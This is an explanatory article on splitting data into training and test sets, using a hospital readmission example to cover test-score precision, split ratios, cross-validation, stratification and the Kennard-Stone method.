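# Train and test splits with matched variable distributions: what they guarantee about generalisation and what they cannot

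## What a held-out test set measures

A predictive model is a rule that takes what someone knows about a case and guesses something they don't know yet. People build these models from past records that include the answer, then want to know how often the models will be right on new cases. To find out, they usually hold back some of the records, often 20 or 30 per cent, while building the model and score the finished model on them. Many also divide the records so that each variable (age, sex, the outcome itself) has the same distribution in both parts. Splitting the records this way takes little effort and gives some assurance about new cases, but how much depends on what the builder wants to claim about them.

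Suppose a hospital wants to predict which patients will be readmitted. It has records of 10,000 admissions, 500 of which (5%) were followed by a readmission. Each record holds features *x*, such as the patient's age and whether the admission was an emergency, and an outcome *y*, which is 1 if a readmission followed and 0 otherwise. These 10,000 records are the data pool, meaning all the records available before the split. The hospital's analysts hold out 2,000 of them for testing and build the model *f* from the other 8,000. If the readmissions divide in proportion, 100 are in the 2,000 test records and 400 are in the other 8,000.

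### Why the error on the training records is too low

The analysts need held-out records because counting the model's mistakes on the 8,000 records they built it from would underestimate its error on new patients. The fitting procedure selected the rule for doing well on those 8,000 records. Some patterns in them hold for patients in general, while others are accidents of who was in the file, and matching either kind improves a rule's score equally during fitting.

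A lookup table is the extreme case. Suppose no two patients share all their features, and a model stores the 8,000 training records. It returns the stored outcome for any patient in the table and predicts "no readmission" for everyone else. This model makes no mistakes on the training records, but it misses all 100 readmissions among the 2,000 held-out records, an error of 5%. Predicting "no readmission" for every patient, without using any training data, gives the same error.

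Modern models are flexible enough to behave like the table. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (Hardt and Recht, 2021) describes an experiment on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images in ten classes. The experimenters replaced the training labels with random ones, which left no relationship between image and label to learn, and then trained an ordinary neural network. Training still drove the loss on those images to zero, but the error on test images was 90%, the same as guessing. With the true labels, a network of the same design also fitted its 50,000 training images perfectly, and it classified between 86 and 89% of the test images correctly. We therefore can't tell from a perfect training score whether a model will do well on new images.

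Medical studies show the same effect at a more ordinary scale. They often report the AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who has the outcome than to one who doesn't (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect). In *Establishment and Validation of a Model of Indwelling Nasogastric Tube*, a study of stroke patients, a random forest (a model that averages many decision trees) reached an AUC of 1.000 on the training records and 0.853 on the test records. *A random forest algorithm-based prediction model*, on pain after orthopaedic surgery, compares a random forest with logistic regression, a much less flexible method. The forest's AUC fell from 0.972 in training to 0.810 in testing, while the regression's fell only from 0.781 to 0.764. The forest's lead was therefore 0.191 on the training records but only 0.046 on the test records. Training scores overstate the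 performance of flexible models most, which makes them especially unreliable for comparing models.

### Training, validation and test sets

Building a model involves more than fitting. Camacho (2025), in *A Set of Rules for Model Validation*, separates the ordinary parameters, which a fitting algorithm works out from the data, from the meta-parameters, which the analyst picks: how many trees to grow, say, or how many variables to keep. The picking needs records of its own. The hospital's analysts might therefore divide their 8,000 again, fitting every candidate version on 6,400 records and comparing the versions on the remaining 1,600. The 6,400 are then the training set, used to fit. The 1,600 are the validation set, used to choose among versions, and the 2,000 are the test set, used to measure the chosen version. (Cross-validation is a common alternative to a fixed validation set. It cuts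 the 8,000 into several parts and lets each part in turn serve as the comparison set.)

A test set is needed as well as a validation set because the chosen version's validation error is also too low. That version was not fitted to the validation records, but it was chosen for doing well on them, which may partly be luck. Suppose the analysts try twenty versions, each of which would make mistakes on about 5% of patients in the long run. On 1,600 validation records, each version will make about 80 mistakes, give or take a few by luck. The luckiest of the twenty might make only 64, and the analysts will pick that one and see an error of 4%. On the 2,000 test records, it should make about 100 mistakes, or 5%. Real candidate versions share many of their mistakes, which shrinks the effect but doesn't change its direction.

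Analysts who repeatedly check a model against the test set and then revise it turn the test set into a second validation set. *A predictive model based on maternal immune-inflammatory markers for ARDS identification*, a study of a breathing disorder in newborns, reports an AUC of 0.827 on its test records, against 0.729 from cross-validation within the training records. It also discloses that the researchers had already accessed the test records during earlier exploratory work. The 95% confidence interval for the test figure runs from 0.712 to 0.923, so the difference may well be due to chance, but the earlier access makes it impossible to tell. Such access is a form of leakage, in which information about the test records reaches the model before the test. Camacho describes a less visible form, in which analysts select the most promising variables using the whole dataset and only afterwards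 split it.

The vocabulary can confuse readers who move between fields. In medical papers, "validation" often means what machine-learning researchers call testing. *An estimand framework to guide model and algorithm validation in predictive modelling* (Alpers and Westphal, 2026) uses "validation set" and "test set" interchangeably.

### Loss, expected error and the i.i.d. assumption

To turn mistakes into a score, the analysts need a loss: a number that states how bad a prediction is, given what happened. The simplest loss charges 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one:

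$$\ell(f(x), y) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } f(x) \neq y \\ 0 & \text{if } f(x) = y \end{cases}$$

The test score is the average loss over the test records. If each error has a loss of 1 and each correct prediction a loss of 0, a model that gets 90 of the 2,000 test records wrong scores 90/2,000, or 4.5%. A hospital that minds missed readmissions more than false alarms could assign a larger loss to missed readmissions.

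Nobody cares about those 2,000 patients as such, since the hospital already knows what happened to them. The quantity of interest is the expected error, the average loss of a fixed model over a whole population:

$$R(f) = \mathbb{E}\,[\,\ell(f(X), Y)\,]$$

Here (*X*, *Y*) stands for the features and outcome of a patient picked at random from that population. Expected error is defined for a particular population, so the same model may well have a different expected error among this hospital's patients than among those of a hospital across the country.

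The link between score and expected error is an assumption about how the records came about. Records are i.i.d., short for independent and identically distributed, if each one is a separate draw from one unchanging distribution *P*. In a formula, the probability of the whole set of *n* records is a product with the same *P* in every factor:

$$P(\text{all } n \text{ records}) = P(x_1, y_1) \times P(x_2, y_2) \times \dots \times P(x_n, y_n)$$

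The multiplication expresses independence, and the repeated *P* expresses identical distribution. If the test records are i.i.d. draws from a population, and the analysts finished the model without them, then the expected loss on each record is *R(f)*, and so is the expected average of 2,000 such losses. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) therefore describes the task as simply estimating a mean. This argument fails for the training records because the model depends on them. A single test score still differs from *R(f)* by chance, but the difference tends to shrink as the test set grows.

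Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, list three conditions that together justify reading a test score as an expected error: the test data are independent of the model, the records are i.i.d., and there are enough of them. They add that weaker versions can suffice, such as a random sample from an existing population, and that no one can test the i.i.d. assumption directly. It works as a guideline for collecting data. Hospital records can violate it. A patient with three admissions contributes three records that are not independent, and a new discharge policy halfway through the period changes the distribution.

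Alpers and Westphal distinguish the performance of one fixed model from the expected performance of the learning algorithm, which would have produced a somewhat different model from different training records. The 4.5% applies to the model the analysts tested. If they then refit on all 10,000 records, they will be using a model that nobody has tested, though it is probably no worse.

### Marginal, joint and conditional distributions

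"The same distribution in both sets" can mean several things, and a small table is enough to separate them. Suppose the hospital's 10,000 admissions divide like this:

| | Readmission | No readmission | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency admission | 320 | 3,680 | 4,000 |
| Planned admission | 180 | 5,820 | 6,000 |
| All | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

The marginal distribution of a variable is its distribution taken alone, and the table has it at the edges: 40% of admissions were emergencies, and 5% led to a readmission. The joint distribution covers the variables together and sits in the four inner cells. Emergencies followed by a readmission make up 3.2% of all admissions, for example, and planned admissions with no readmission 58.2%. A conditional distribution comes from looking inside one row or column. Among emergencies the readmission rate is 320/4,000, or 8%; among planned admissions it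 is 180/6,000, or 3%. The three fit together by multiplication:

$$P(\text{emergency, readmission}) = P(\text{emergency}) \times P(\text{readmission} \mid \text{emergency}) = 0.40 \times 0.08 = 0.032$$

A model predicts readmission using the difference between the 8% rate after emergency admissions and the 3% rate after other admissions, and its expected error depends on the whole joint distribution. Matching usually applies only to the marginal distributions, which describe each variable separately. A test set of 2,000 that matches the pool on both variables has 800 emergencies and 100 readmissions. Those totals do not determine how many of the 100 readmissions followed an emergency, which would be 64 if the joint distribution matched too.

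### From the score to a claim about new patients

Someone who says that a model "generalises" on the strength of a test score is making two inferences. The sampling inference runs from the score to the expected error in the population that the data pool came from. The transfer inference runs from that population to the population of use, the cases the model will meet once the hospital puts it to work. Write *R*<sub>pool</sub> and *R*<sub>use</sub> for the expected error of the same model in each. Then the amount by which the test score misleads about performance in use splits in two:

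$$R_{\text{use}} - \text{score} = \underbrace{(R_{\text{pool}} - \text{score})}_{\text{sampling}} + \underbrace{(R_{\text{use}} - R_{\text{pool}})}_{\text{transfer}}$$

Probability theory covers the sampling part under the conditions above, and more test records make it smaller. The transfer part depends on how closely future patients, and the relationship between their features and outcomes, resemble those in the pool, so adding test records doesn't change it. An analyst who has only the pool has to assume how close that resemblance is.

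Different fields draw roughly this distinction under different names. Freiesleben and Zezulka speak of generalization and extrapolation inferences. *Developing clinical prediction models* uses "reproducibility" for accurate predictions in new patients from the same population and "transportability" for accurate predictions in a different but related one. *Targeted validation* (Sperrin, Riley and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the distinction with T-MACS, a model that predicts heart attacks in emergency patients with chest pain. If Hospital A in Manchester wants to use it, the relevant test is on Hospital A's patients, and how well the model does elsewhere hardly matters. If Hospital B in London then wants to use the same model, someone has to test it again because the population is different.

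In principle, one design could remove the need for the transfer inference. Nickel (2024) points out in *No Free Delivery Service* that when researchers control data collection and draw a large test set at random from the distribution they care about, they can interpret the test score without further assumptions about the world. Hospital archives are not collected this way, since they contain whichever patients came in, with whatever details the staff recorded.

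Matching the training and test sets affects only the sampling inference. A random split already draws both sets from one distribution, as *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (2021) notes, so any difference between them is due to chance. One random draw might put 88 readmissions in the hospital's test set and another 112. A split matched on the outcome puts 100 there every time, which usefully removes that variation. Matching doesn't help with the transfer inference, because both sets still come from the same 10,000 records.

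Suppose the hospital counts only readmissions to its own wards. Patients readmitted to another hospital are then recorded as "no readmission" in both the training set and the test set. The sets can match perfectly and the score can be excellent even though both contain this error. Camacho states the general rule that test data split off from a single block are independent of the training data only in what the analysts do after the split, and share everything that happened before it, including how the data were produced. *Leveraging Machine Learning for Official Statistics* (2024) concludes that validity beyond the given population is out of reach when the split itself makes the two distributions equal. This is right about what the split can show, but the model may still work well elsewhere.

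Models sometimes work outside the places that supplied their training data. Alpers and Westphal used records from a large stroke trial of the 1990s to predict death within 14 days, and tested models in countries left out of training. Across five countries, the AUC was on average 0.012 lower than for new patients from the training countries (95% confidence interval 0.051 lower to 0.028 higher). The average loss was small and could have been zero, though results varied a good deal between countries. They could test this because the trial had recorded each patient's country.

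A test result requires the least extrapolation when the model will be used on the next patients at the same hospital. Sperrin and colleagues argue that a careful test within the development data may then be sufficient, especially if the dataset is large. There is still a gap in time, because the hospital tests the model on past admissions and uses it on later ones.

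## How much data to hold out and how precise the score is

The hospital's model made 90 mistakes on its 2,000 test records, a score of 4.5%. On another random 2,000 admissions, the same model might have scored 4.1% or 5.2%. How much the score varies depends on the number of test records and hardly at all on their share of the pool. More test records give a steadier score but leave fewer to build the model from. Holding out 20 or 30 per cent is a compromise that people mostly adopt out of habit.

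### The guarantee for one fixed model

Suppose the analysts finish the model before they touch the test records, and the records are i.i.d. The score is then unbiased, meaning that its expected value is the expected error *R*. With a loss of 0 or 1, each test record works like a toss of a biased coin that lands on "mistake" with probability *R*. One toss has variance *R*(1 − *R*), and averaging *n* independent tosses divides that by *n*. The square root of the result is the standard error, the typical distance between the score and *R*:

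$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{R(1-R)}{n}}$$

The analysts don't know *R*, so they use the score in its place. The standard error is then √(0.045 × 0.955 / 2,000), or 0.46 percentage points. With this many mistakes, the possible scores closely follow a bell curve, and about 95% of them fall within 1.96 standard errors of *R*, which gives an interval from 3.6% to 5.4%. Schulz-Kümpel, Fischer and colleagues (2024), in *Constructing Confidence Intervals for "the" Generalization Error*, compared 13 ways of putting an interval around a model's error. They point out that this is easy with a separate i.i.d. test set, and becomes difficult when researchers want to use all their data for the final model.

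The bell curve is an approximation. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard theorem of probability, needs no approximation and holds for any loss between 0 and 1:

$$P\big(|\text{score} - R| \geq \varepsilon\big) \leq 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$$

To prove the bound, let *L*<sub>i</sub> be the loss on record *i* and let *s* be any positive number. The score exceeds *R* by at least ε exactly when *e* raised to the power *s*Σ(*L*<sub>i</sub> − *R*) reaches *e*<sup>*sn*ε</sup>. By Markov's inequality, the chance that a positive quantity reaches a given level is at most its mean divided by that level. Because the records are independent, the mean here is a product of *n* factors, and because each loss lies between 0 and 1, no factor is larger than *e*<sup>*s*²/8</sup>. The chance is therefore at most *e*<sup>*n*(*s*²/8 − *s*ε)</sup>. This is smallest at *s* = 4ε, where it equals *e*<sup>−2*n*ε²</sup>.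 Doubling it also covers scores that are too low by at least ε.

To get a 95% guarantee, set the right-hand side to 0.05 and solve for ε:

$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln 40}{2n}} = \sqrt{\frac{3.689}{4{,}000}} \approx 0.030$$

So the chance is at least 95% that the score lies within 3.0 percentage points of the expected error. For a score of 4.5%, that gives an interval from 1.5% to 7.5%, more than three times as wide as the bell-curve interval. It is wider because the bound has to hold for every model, including one that is wrong half the time, whose scores vary much more. The bound is most useful for planning, before anyone has a score. For instance, guaranteeing that the score lies within one percentage point of the expected error, with the same 95% chance, would take about 18,400 test records, nearly twice the hospital's whole pool.

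Both calculations are for a single model. Analysts who try several on the same test set need wider margins.

### Recall depends on the readmissions alone

Predicting "no readmission" for everyone has an error rate of 5%, so the model's 4.5% error rate is little evidence of whether it is useful. The hospital will care more about recall, the share of actual readmissions that the model flags. If 30 of the 90 mistakes were missed readmissions and the other 60 were false alarms, the model flagged 70 of the 100 readmissions in the test set, a recall of 70%.

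The other 1,900 test records contribute nothing to this figure. Its standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{100}} \approx 0.046$$

or 4.6 percentage points, which puts the 95% interval at roughly 61% to 79%. (Hoeffding's bound for 100 records is 13.6 points.) The false-alarm rate, 60 out of 1,900 or 3.2%, has a standard error of only 0.4 points. Halving the standard error of recall would take 400 test readmissions. At a 5% readmission rate that means 8,000 test records, leaving the analysts 100 readmissions to learn from.

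AUC, the measure of how well a model ranks patients by risk, is also imprecise when the test set has few events (cases where the outcome occurs). In *Validation in prediction research*, Steyerberg discusses a 2018 leukaemia study that built a model on 44 patients and tested it on 10. Three of the 10 relapsed, and the model separated them perfectly from the other seven. Steyerberg simulated tests of that size 100,000 times. A model with a true AUC of 0.8 scored a perfect 1.0 in 15% of them, and the middle 95% of its scores ran from 0.43, which is worse than guessing, to 1.0. With 100 events and 233 non-events, the range narrowed to 0.75–0.85, and with 500 events to 0.78–0.82. Steyerberg recommends at least 100 events, exactly the number in the hospital's test set, but prefers more and calls even that minimum debatable.

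### Training size against test precision

The table shows how precise the score would be with different shares of the hospital's 10,000 records held out, for a model with a 4.5% error rate and 70% recall.

| Share held out | Test records | Test readmissions | Standard error of error rate (points) | Standard error of recall (points) | 95% Hoeffding bound on error rate (points) | Readmissions left for building |
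|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 50 | 0.66 | 6.5 | 4.3 | 450 |
| 20% | 2,000 | 100 | 0.46 | 4.6 | 3.0 | 400 |
| 30% | 3,000 | 150 | 0.38 | 3.7 | 2.5 | 350 |
| 50% | 5,000 | 250 | 0.29 | 2.9 | 1.9 | 250 |

Precision improves with the square root of the number of test records, so each additional thousand records improves it by less than the one before. Raising the held-out share from 20% to 50% cuts the standard error of recall by 1.7 percentage points but removes 150 of the 400 readmissions available for building the model.

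Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024) show how much such a loss can matter with a simulation in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*. They used the records of 20,207 trauma patients from the CRASH-2 trial, of whom 3,089 died within 28 days. They drew samples of between 200 and 10,000 patients, 500 times at each size, split each sample 70/30, and fitted a logistic regression with four real predictors and ten columns of pure noise. A model built on all the patients had an AUC of 0.815. In the small samples, the models scored higher than that on their training records and much lower on the test records, and the test scores varied widely. They varied even more when only 10% of the records were held out. In the largest samples, the gap between training and test scores was negligible.

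Refitting the chosen model on the whole pool after the test lets it learn from the held-out records too. The test score then probably slightly understates the refitted model's performance, and does so by more when a larger share was held out.

### The √p:1 ratio

The most common split, 80/20, has little justification. Joseph (2022), in *Optimal Ratio for Data Splitting*, calls it a rule of thumb and traces it to the Pareto principle, the saying that 20% of causes produce 80% of effects. Joseph also lists researchers who had studied the question and disagreed with each other. Their recommendations for the test set included a third of the data, a quarter to a half, exactly half, and a share that approaches 100% as the data grow.

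Joseph's own answer comes from a case simple enough to solve. Take *N* records and hold out a fraction γ, so that *n* = *N*(1 − γ) records are for training and *m* = *N*γ for testing. Fit a linear regression with *p* parameters and score it by squared error. Assume that a linear model of this form is correct, that the noise around it has the same variance σ² everywhere, and that the two sets match in a specific sense: the average product of any two features, and the average square of each, are the same in both. A random split meets the last condition approximately. The expected score is then

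$$E\{\text{score}\} = \sigma^2\left(1 + \frac{p}{n}\right)$$

Here σ² is noise that no model can remove, and σ²*p*/*n* is the price of estimating *p* parameters from *n* records. The variance of the score is close to 2σ⁴/*m*. Joseph wants both the error and its variability to be small, so he minimises the expected square of the score, which equals the squared mean plus the variance. For large *N* this comes to

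$$\sigma^4\left\{1 + \frac{2p}{N(1-\gamma)} + \frac{2}{N\gamma}\right\}$$

The middle term grows as the test set takes records from training, and the last term shrinks. Setting the derivative with respect to γ to zero gives *p*/(1 − γ)² = 1/γ², and therefore

$$\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma} = \sqrt{p}$$

The best ratio of training to test records is thus √*p* to 1, whatever the size of the pool. With 16 parameters it is 4:1, the familiar 80/20 split. A 70/30 split would suit a model with five or six parameters, and a model with 81 should have 90/10. Splitting the training part again in the same ratio gives a three-way split, which is 64:16:20 for 16 parameters. The hospital's three-way split happens to have the same proportions.

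Assuming that the linear model is correct is a strong assumption. Joseph's worked example predicts the strength of concrete from eight measurements. A stepwise search over their squares and pairwise products selected a model with 41 parameters, which gives a test share of 13.5%. Joseph suspected that the true relationship needed further terms and rounded down to 10%. The suspicion was reasonable, because a linear model with squares and products did clearly worse on the test records than three more flexible methods. When half the data was held out instead, all four methods made larger errors, and a random forest did better than a method that had beaten it at 90/10.

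For a pool of 10,000, the exact ratio barely matters by Joseph's criterion. With 16 parameters, the quantity in curly brackets is 1.0050 at a 20% test share and 1.0052 at 30%. The criterion also counts the full effect of removing the test records from training, although Joseph expects analysts to refit the chosen method on all the data afterwards. It measures squared error on a continuous outcome, so it doesn't account for the hospital's shortage of readmissions. The ratio is a sensible default for regression on small datasets, but much less useful for the hospital.

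In *Optimal Data Splitting for Holdout Cross-Validation in Large Covariance Matrix Estimation*, Lamrani, Bongiorno and Potters (2025) studied a different problem, estimating how a large number of variables move together. They found that the best split ratio grows with the square root of the number of variables, whereas the usual advice is to test on 10 to 30% of the data whatever the problem.

A different aim can call for more test data than training data. Dubbs (2021) also studied linear regression, using random matrix theory (the study of large tables of random numbers), but looked for the split whose test error comes closest to σ², the true noise. A small training set is then penalised only for raising the score above σ². Squaring that excess gives a term in *p*²/*n*², which shrinks much faster than Joseph's 2*p*/*n* as *n* grows, so the best training set grows only in proportion to *N*<sup>2/3</sup>.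 For 10,000 records and 16 variables, Dubbs's formula gives about 2,560 training records, a split of 26/74, and for a million records the training share falls to about 6%. This split suits someone who wants to know how much of the outcome is noise, but a hospital that wants good predictions has good reason to train on more.

### Cross-validation

The analysts can avoid much of the trade-off between training and test data by cross-validating on the whole pool, which uses every record for both. *k*-fold cross-validation splits the records into *k* equal parts, called folds. With five folds, the hospital would build five models, training each on 8,000 records and testing it on the other 2,000. The average score then covers all 10,000 records and all 500 readmissions.

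If the five models are much alike, the variance of that average is about a fifth of a single holdout's, so the standard error of recall would fall from 4.6 points to about 2.0. Repeating the random holdout five times takes the same amount of computing but reduces the variance less, because some records land in several test sets and others in none. A formula from O'Connell and Speiser (2026), in *A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance*, gives five random 20% holdouts about 1.8 times the variance of five folds. O'Connell and Speiser proved that, for large samples and a given training size, no scheme of this kind has a smaller variance than *k*-fold. They also dispute the common claim that more folds make the estimate less stable because the training sets overlap more. In their analysis, the leading part of the variance doesn't depend on the number of folds, and leaving out one record at a time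 usually gives the smallest variance.

A holdout estimates the error of one model. Cross-validation averages over five models, none of which the hospital will use, so it estimates the learning algorithm's expected performance when trained on 8,000 such records. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, proved a version of this for ordinary linear regression with normally distributed noise. In that setting, the cross-validation score depends only on the residuals, the gaps between the observed outcomes and the fitted line, while the true error of the fitted model depends only on its coefficients. For given features, the residuals and coefficients are statistically independent, so the score carries no information about whether this particular fit is better than average.

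The two errors are often close. Schulz-Kümpel and colleagues say the difference is negligible for methods that learn quickly from data but can be substantial for flexible ones, such as random forests with many features. A holdout also loses some of its advantage if the analysts refit the model on the whole pool.

The larger practical problem is that the 2.0-point margin of error above was calculated as if the 10,000 losses were independent. They aren't quite independent, because each record is used to test one model and train the other four. Bates and colleagues simulated a hard case, with 90 records and 1,000 features, in which intervals that should have missed the true error 10% of the time missed it 31% of the time. The intervals needed to be about 1.6 times as wide to achieve the intended 10%. The hospital has far more records per feature, so its discrepancy should be smaller, but no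 simple formula gives its size. Bates and colleagues propose a nested form of cross-validation that estimates the margin better but requires many more fits. A holdout's interval is wider, but the analysts can calculate it with a one-line formula.

### The clinical objection to random splitting

Many clinical statisticians think the random holdout is a mistake. Steyerberg concludes that "random data splitting should be abolished" for validating prediction models, and Collins and colleagues advise against it almost as strongly. They argue that splitting a small dataset leaves too few records to build a reliable model and too few to test it. In a large dataset, they argue, the model hardly overfits, so its score on the training records is already about right and the test set adds nothing.

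Collins and colleagues also worry that researchers who dislike their test score can cheat by splitting again with new random seeds until they get a better one, which readers of the published paper cannot detect. Smith (2025), in *Some critiques of data-splitting and the stepwise procedure*, reports a related criticism from the statistician Frank Harrell. When a procedure also selects the variables, it may select different ones on a different split, so the holdout validates only one of the many models the procedure could have produced.

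Their alternative is to build the model on all the data and use cross-validation or the bootstrap to correct its training score. For the bootstrap, the analysts draw 10,000 records from the pool at random, allowing repeats, build a new model on that sample, and score it on both the sample and the original pool. The difference between the two scores is the optimism, the amount by which a model's score on its own training data is too high. They repeat this about 500 times and subtract the average optimism from the original model's training score. If that model had an AUC of 0.80 on its training records and the average optimism was 0.03, they would report 0.77. In the CRASH-2 simulation, the bootstrap came closer to the true value of 0.815 than the 70/30 split did.

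The argument is convincing for small datasets, but for large ones it holds only for simple models. Steyerberg's example of a safe case has more than 100,000 events and fewer than 100 predictors, whereas the hospital has 500 events. Flexible models can fit even large datasets perfectly and still make many mistakes on new records, as the CIFAR-10 network did. Evaluating such models therefore requires records left out of the fitting, through either a holdout or cross-validation, whatever the sample size.

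The hospital's choice depends on the model. If it is a logistic regression that takes a second to fit, five- or ten-fold cross-validation uses the 500 readmissions better than a single holdout containing 100 of them. A single holdout is still reasonable in several other situations.

Holding out data does little harm when the pool is very large. A hospital network with a million admissions and 50,000 readmissions could hold out just 2% and still have about 1,000 readmissions in the test set. The standard error of recall would be about 1.4 points, and the model's builders would hardly notice the loss of data. Steyerberg acknowledges that some would call splitting at this scale "inefficient, but innocent". The example also shows why it is better to choose the size of a test set by the number of events needed than by a percentage.

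Slow training is another. Collins and colleagues accept a split for deep learning models that take too long to refit, provided that both sets are very large. Buturović (2026), in *On Cross-Validation for Hyperparameter Optimization of Deep Learning Image Classifiers*, compared five-fold cross-validation with a fixed holdout for tuning such models. Cross-validation took about five times as much training. On chest X-rays, it brought the AUC estimated during tuning closer to the AUC on a large separate test set, by 0.116 with 100 images but only 0.012 with 3,000. The final models were about equally good either way. The extra training is much easier to justify with 100 images than with 3,000.

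Shared benchmarks need a fixed test set because scores are easiest to compare when every team is tested on the same records, and because the organisers can then keep the answers to themselves. Cross-validation would require giving every team all the answers and trusting them not to train on a fold while it is being used for testing. Data-sharing rules can also force a split, for example when two hospitals may not combine their records.

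Cross-validation and the bootstrap are fair only if the analysts repeat every step of model building in each round, including the choice of variables. Smith describes a workplace where clinical judgement plays a part in that choice. If the hospital's analysts drop a variable after talking to the ward doctors, they can't repeat that conversation in each of 500 rounds. If they put a test set aside before the conversation, the score on it reflects that decision as well as the other steps.

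## Methods for making the two sets match

If the hospital's analysts draw 2,000 of the 10,000 admissions at random, the test set will contain 100 of the 500 readmissions on average. The variance of that number is

$$2{,}000 \times 0.05 \times 0.95 \times \frac{8{,}000}{9{,}999} \approx 76$$

where the last factor is there because the analysts don't put records back between draws. The standard deviation is therefore about 8.7, and about 95% of draws will put between 83 and 117 readmissions in the test set. Matching methods reduce this kind of variation. The simplest fixes one or two proportions and leaves the rest to chance, while the most elaborate choose each test record for its position among all the others.

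### Stratified random splitting

A stratified split on the outcome takes four steps:

1. Separate the records into classes: 500 with a readmission and 9,500 without.
2. Shuffle each class.
3. Move the first 20% of each class to the test set, which gives it 100 readmissions and 1,900 other admissions.
4. Put everything else in the training set.

The analysts can stratify on two variables by crossing them. Outcome and type of admission make four cells, and taking 20% of each gives a test set of 64 emergency admissions with a readmission, 36 planned admissions with one, 736 emergency admissions without one and 1,164 planned admissions without one. This matches the joint distribution of the two variables as well as their marginal distributions. The analysts first cut a continuous variable such as age into bands. But each added variable multiplies the number of cells. Ten yes/no variables make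 1,024 cells, more than there are readmissions, and a cell with one or two records is too small to divide 80/20.

Stratifying on the outcome makes the score steadier, but not by much. Take a fixed model with 70% recall and a 5% false-alarm rate. It is wrong about *e*₁ = 30% of readmissions and *e*₀ = 5% of other patients. With a readmission rate of π = 5%, its expected error *R* is 6.25%. The variance of its loss on one random record splits into two parts:

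$$\underbrace{R(1-R)}_{0.0586} = \underbrace{\pi e_1(1-e_1) + (1-\pi)e_0(1-e_0)}_{\text{within classes: } 0.0556} + \underbrace{\pi(1-\pi)(e_1-e_0)^2}_{\text{between classes: } 0.0030}$$

The within-class part comes from luck in which readmitted patients, and which other patients, land in the test set. The between-class part comes from luck in how many of each there are. A random test set has both kinds of luck, so the variance of its score is the whole 0.0586 divided by 2,000. A stratified test set has the same readmission rate as the pool, and the pool's rate varies only as much as a sample of 10,000 does:

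$$\text{Var(score)} \approx \frac{0.0556}{2{,}000} + \frac{0.0030}{10{,}000}$$

The standard error of the error rate falls from 0.541 to 0.530 percentage points. Adding about 84 records to a random test set would have achieved the same reduction. The standard error of recall also changes little, from about 4.60 points when the number of readmissions varies to 4.58 when it is exactly 100.

The gain is larger when more of the variance lies between the classes. Suppose the hospital also predicts the cost of each admission, and that 1% of admissions are so expensive that their average loss is 100, against 1 for the rest. If the standard deviation of the losses within each group equals their mean, stratifying on that 1% cuts the standard error of the average loss from 0.31 to 0.25. A random test set would need about 3,300 records to reach the same standard error.

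Stratification also helps with small samples, where a random split can leave the test set with no cases of a rare outcome. If a clinic has 200 admissions, including 10 readmissions, and holds out 40 records at random, there is a 10% chance that the test set will contain no readmissions, and the clinic won't be able to calculate recall. A stratified split always puts two readmissions in the test set, so the clinic can calculate recall, although the only possible values are 0, 50 and 100%.

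Stratifying on the outcome is worth doing because it has no downside and can keep a small study from ending up with a useless test set. With 500 readmissions in the pool, though, it is unlikely to change what the analysts can conclude.

### Iterative stratification for several outcomes

Some models predict several outcomes at once. Suppose the hospital also wants to predict infections, which followed 200 admissions, and falls, which followed 30. A patient can have any combination of the three outcomes. Stratifying on each outcome separately would produce three different splits. Stratifying on every combination works for three outcomes but not for many, because too few records share each combination. *On the Stratification of Multi-Label Data* (Sechidis, Tsoumakas and Vlahavas, 2011) describes a collection of 16,105 records with 15,806 different combinations, nearly one per record.

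Their alternative, iterative stratification, balances each outcome individually within a single split:

1. Calculate how many records each set should have, in total and with each outcome. The test set should have 2,000 records, with 6 falls, 40 infections and 100 readmissions.
2. Pick the outcome with the fewest unassigned records, which at the start is falls.
3. Send each record with that outcome to whichever set still needs the most of them. If there is a tie, choose the set that needs more records overall, and after that choose at random.
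4. After each assignment, update all the counts it affects. If a patient who fell was also readmitted, the set that received the record now needs one fewer readmission.
5. Return to step 2 until every record with an outcome has a place, then use the remaining records to fill up the sets.

The algorithm places rare outcomes first because mistakes with them are hard to correct. If it placed readmissions first, the 30 falls might be split unevenly between the two sets, with none left to restore the balance. An early imbalance in readmissions matters less because hundreds remain to even it out. The analysts should also shuffle the records beforehand. The training set needs 24 falls and the test set 6, so the first 18 falls in the file all go to training. In a file sorted by date, those would be the earliest ones.

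Sechidis and colleagues compared iterative stratification with random splitting and with stratifying on combinations of outcomes, using 13 datasets. One dataset had 1,702 records and 53 outcomes, so ten-fold cross-validation gave 530 pairs of fold and outcome. Random splitting left 95 of those pairs without a positive case, and iterative stratification left 47. No method could have reached zero, because some outcomes occurred only once in the whole dataset. Scores varied most from fold to fold under random splitting in almost all cases. Stratifying on combinations worked slightly better than iterative stratification when there were few combinations, as in a dataset of 2,407 images with 15 combinations.

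The iterative method allows the set sizes to differ slightly from their targets in order to get the proportions right. In a dataset of 87,856 records, the sizes were off by 71 records on average, which hardly matters. The method also balances each outcome separately, ignoring which outcomes occur together. *A Network Perspective on Stratification of Multi-Label Data* (2017) extends it to balance pairs of outcomes too.

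### Kennard-Stone and DUPLEX

Stratification needs classes or bands. Chemists who calibrate instruments have long used methods that need neither, because they work with distances between records. The oldest of these is the Kennard-Stone algorithm of 1969, also known as CADEX. Stevens and Ramirez-Lopez (2026), in *Selecting representative calibration samples*, give its steps:

1. Put the two records that are farthest apart in the training set.
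2. For each remaining record, find the distance to the nearest training record. Move the record for which this distance is greatest to the training set.
3. Repeat step 2 until the training set is full. The leftover records are the test set.

Suppose age is the only variable and ten patients are aged 20, 35, 50, 54, 58, 60, 62, 65, 70 and 95. The algorithm starts with 20 and 95. It then adds 58, which is 37 years from the nearer of those two, followed by 35, 70, 50, 65 and 54. With eight patients in the training set, the two left for testing are 60 and 62. The training set covers the whole range of ages, as the method intends, but the test set cannot show how the model does on young or very old patients. Stevens and Ramirez-Lopez also warn that the algorithm tends to pick outliers. In hospital records, the first outlier chosen could well be a typing error.

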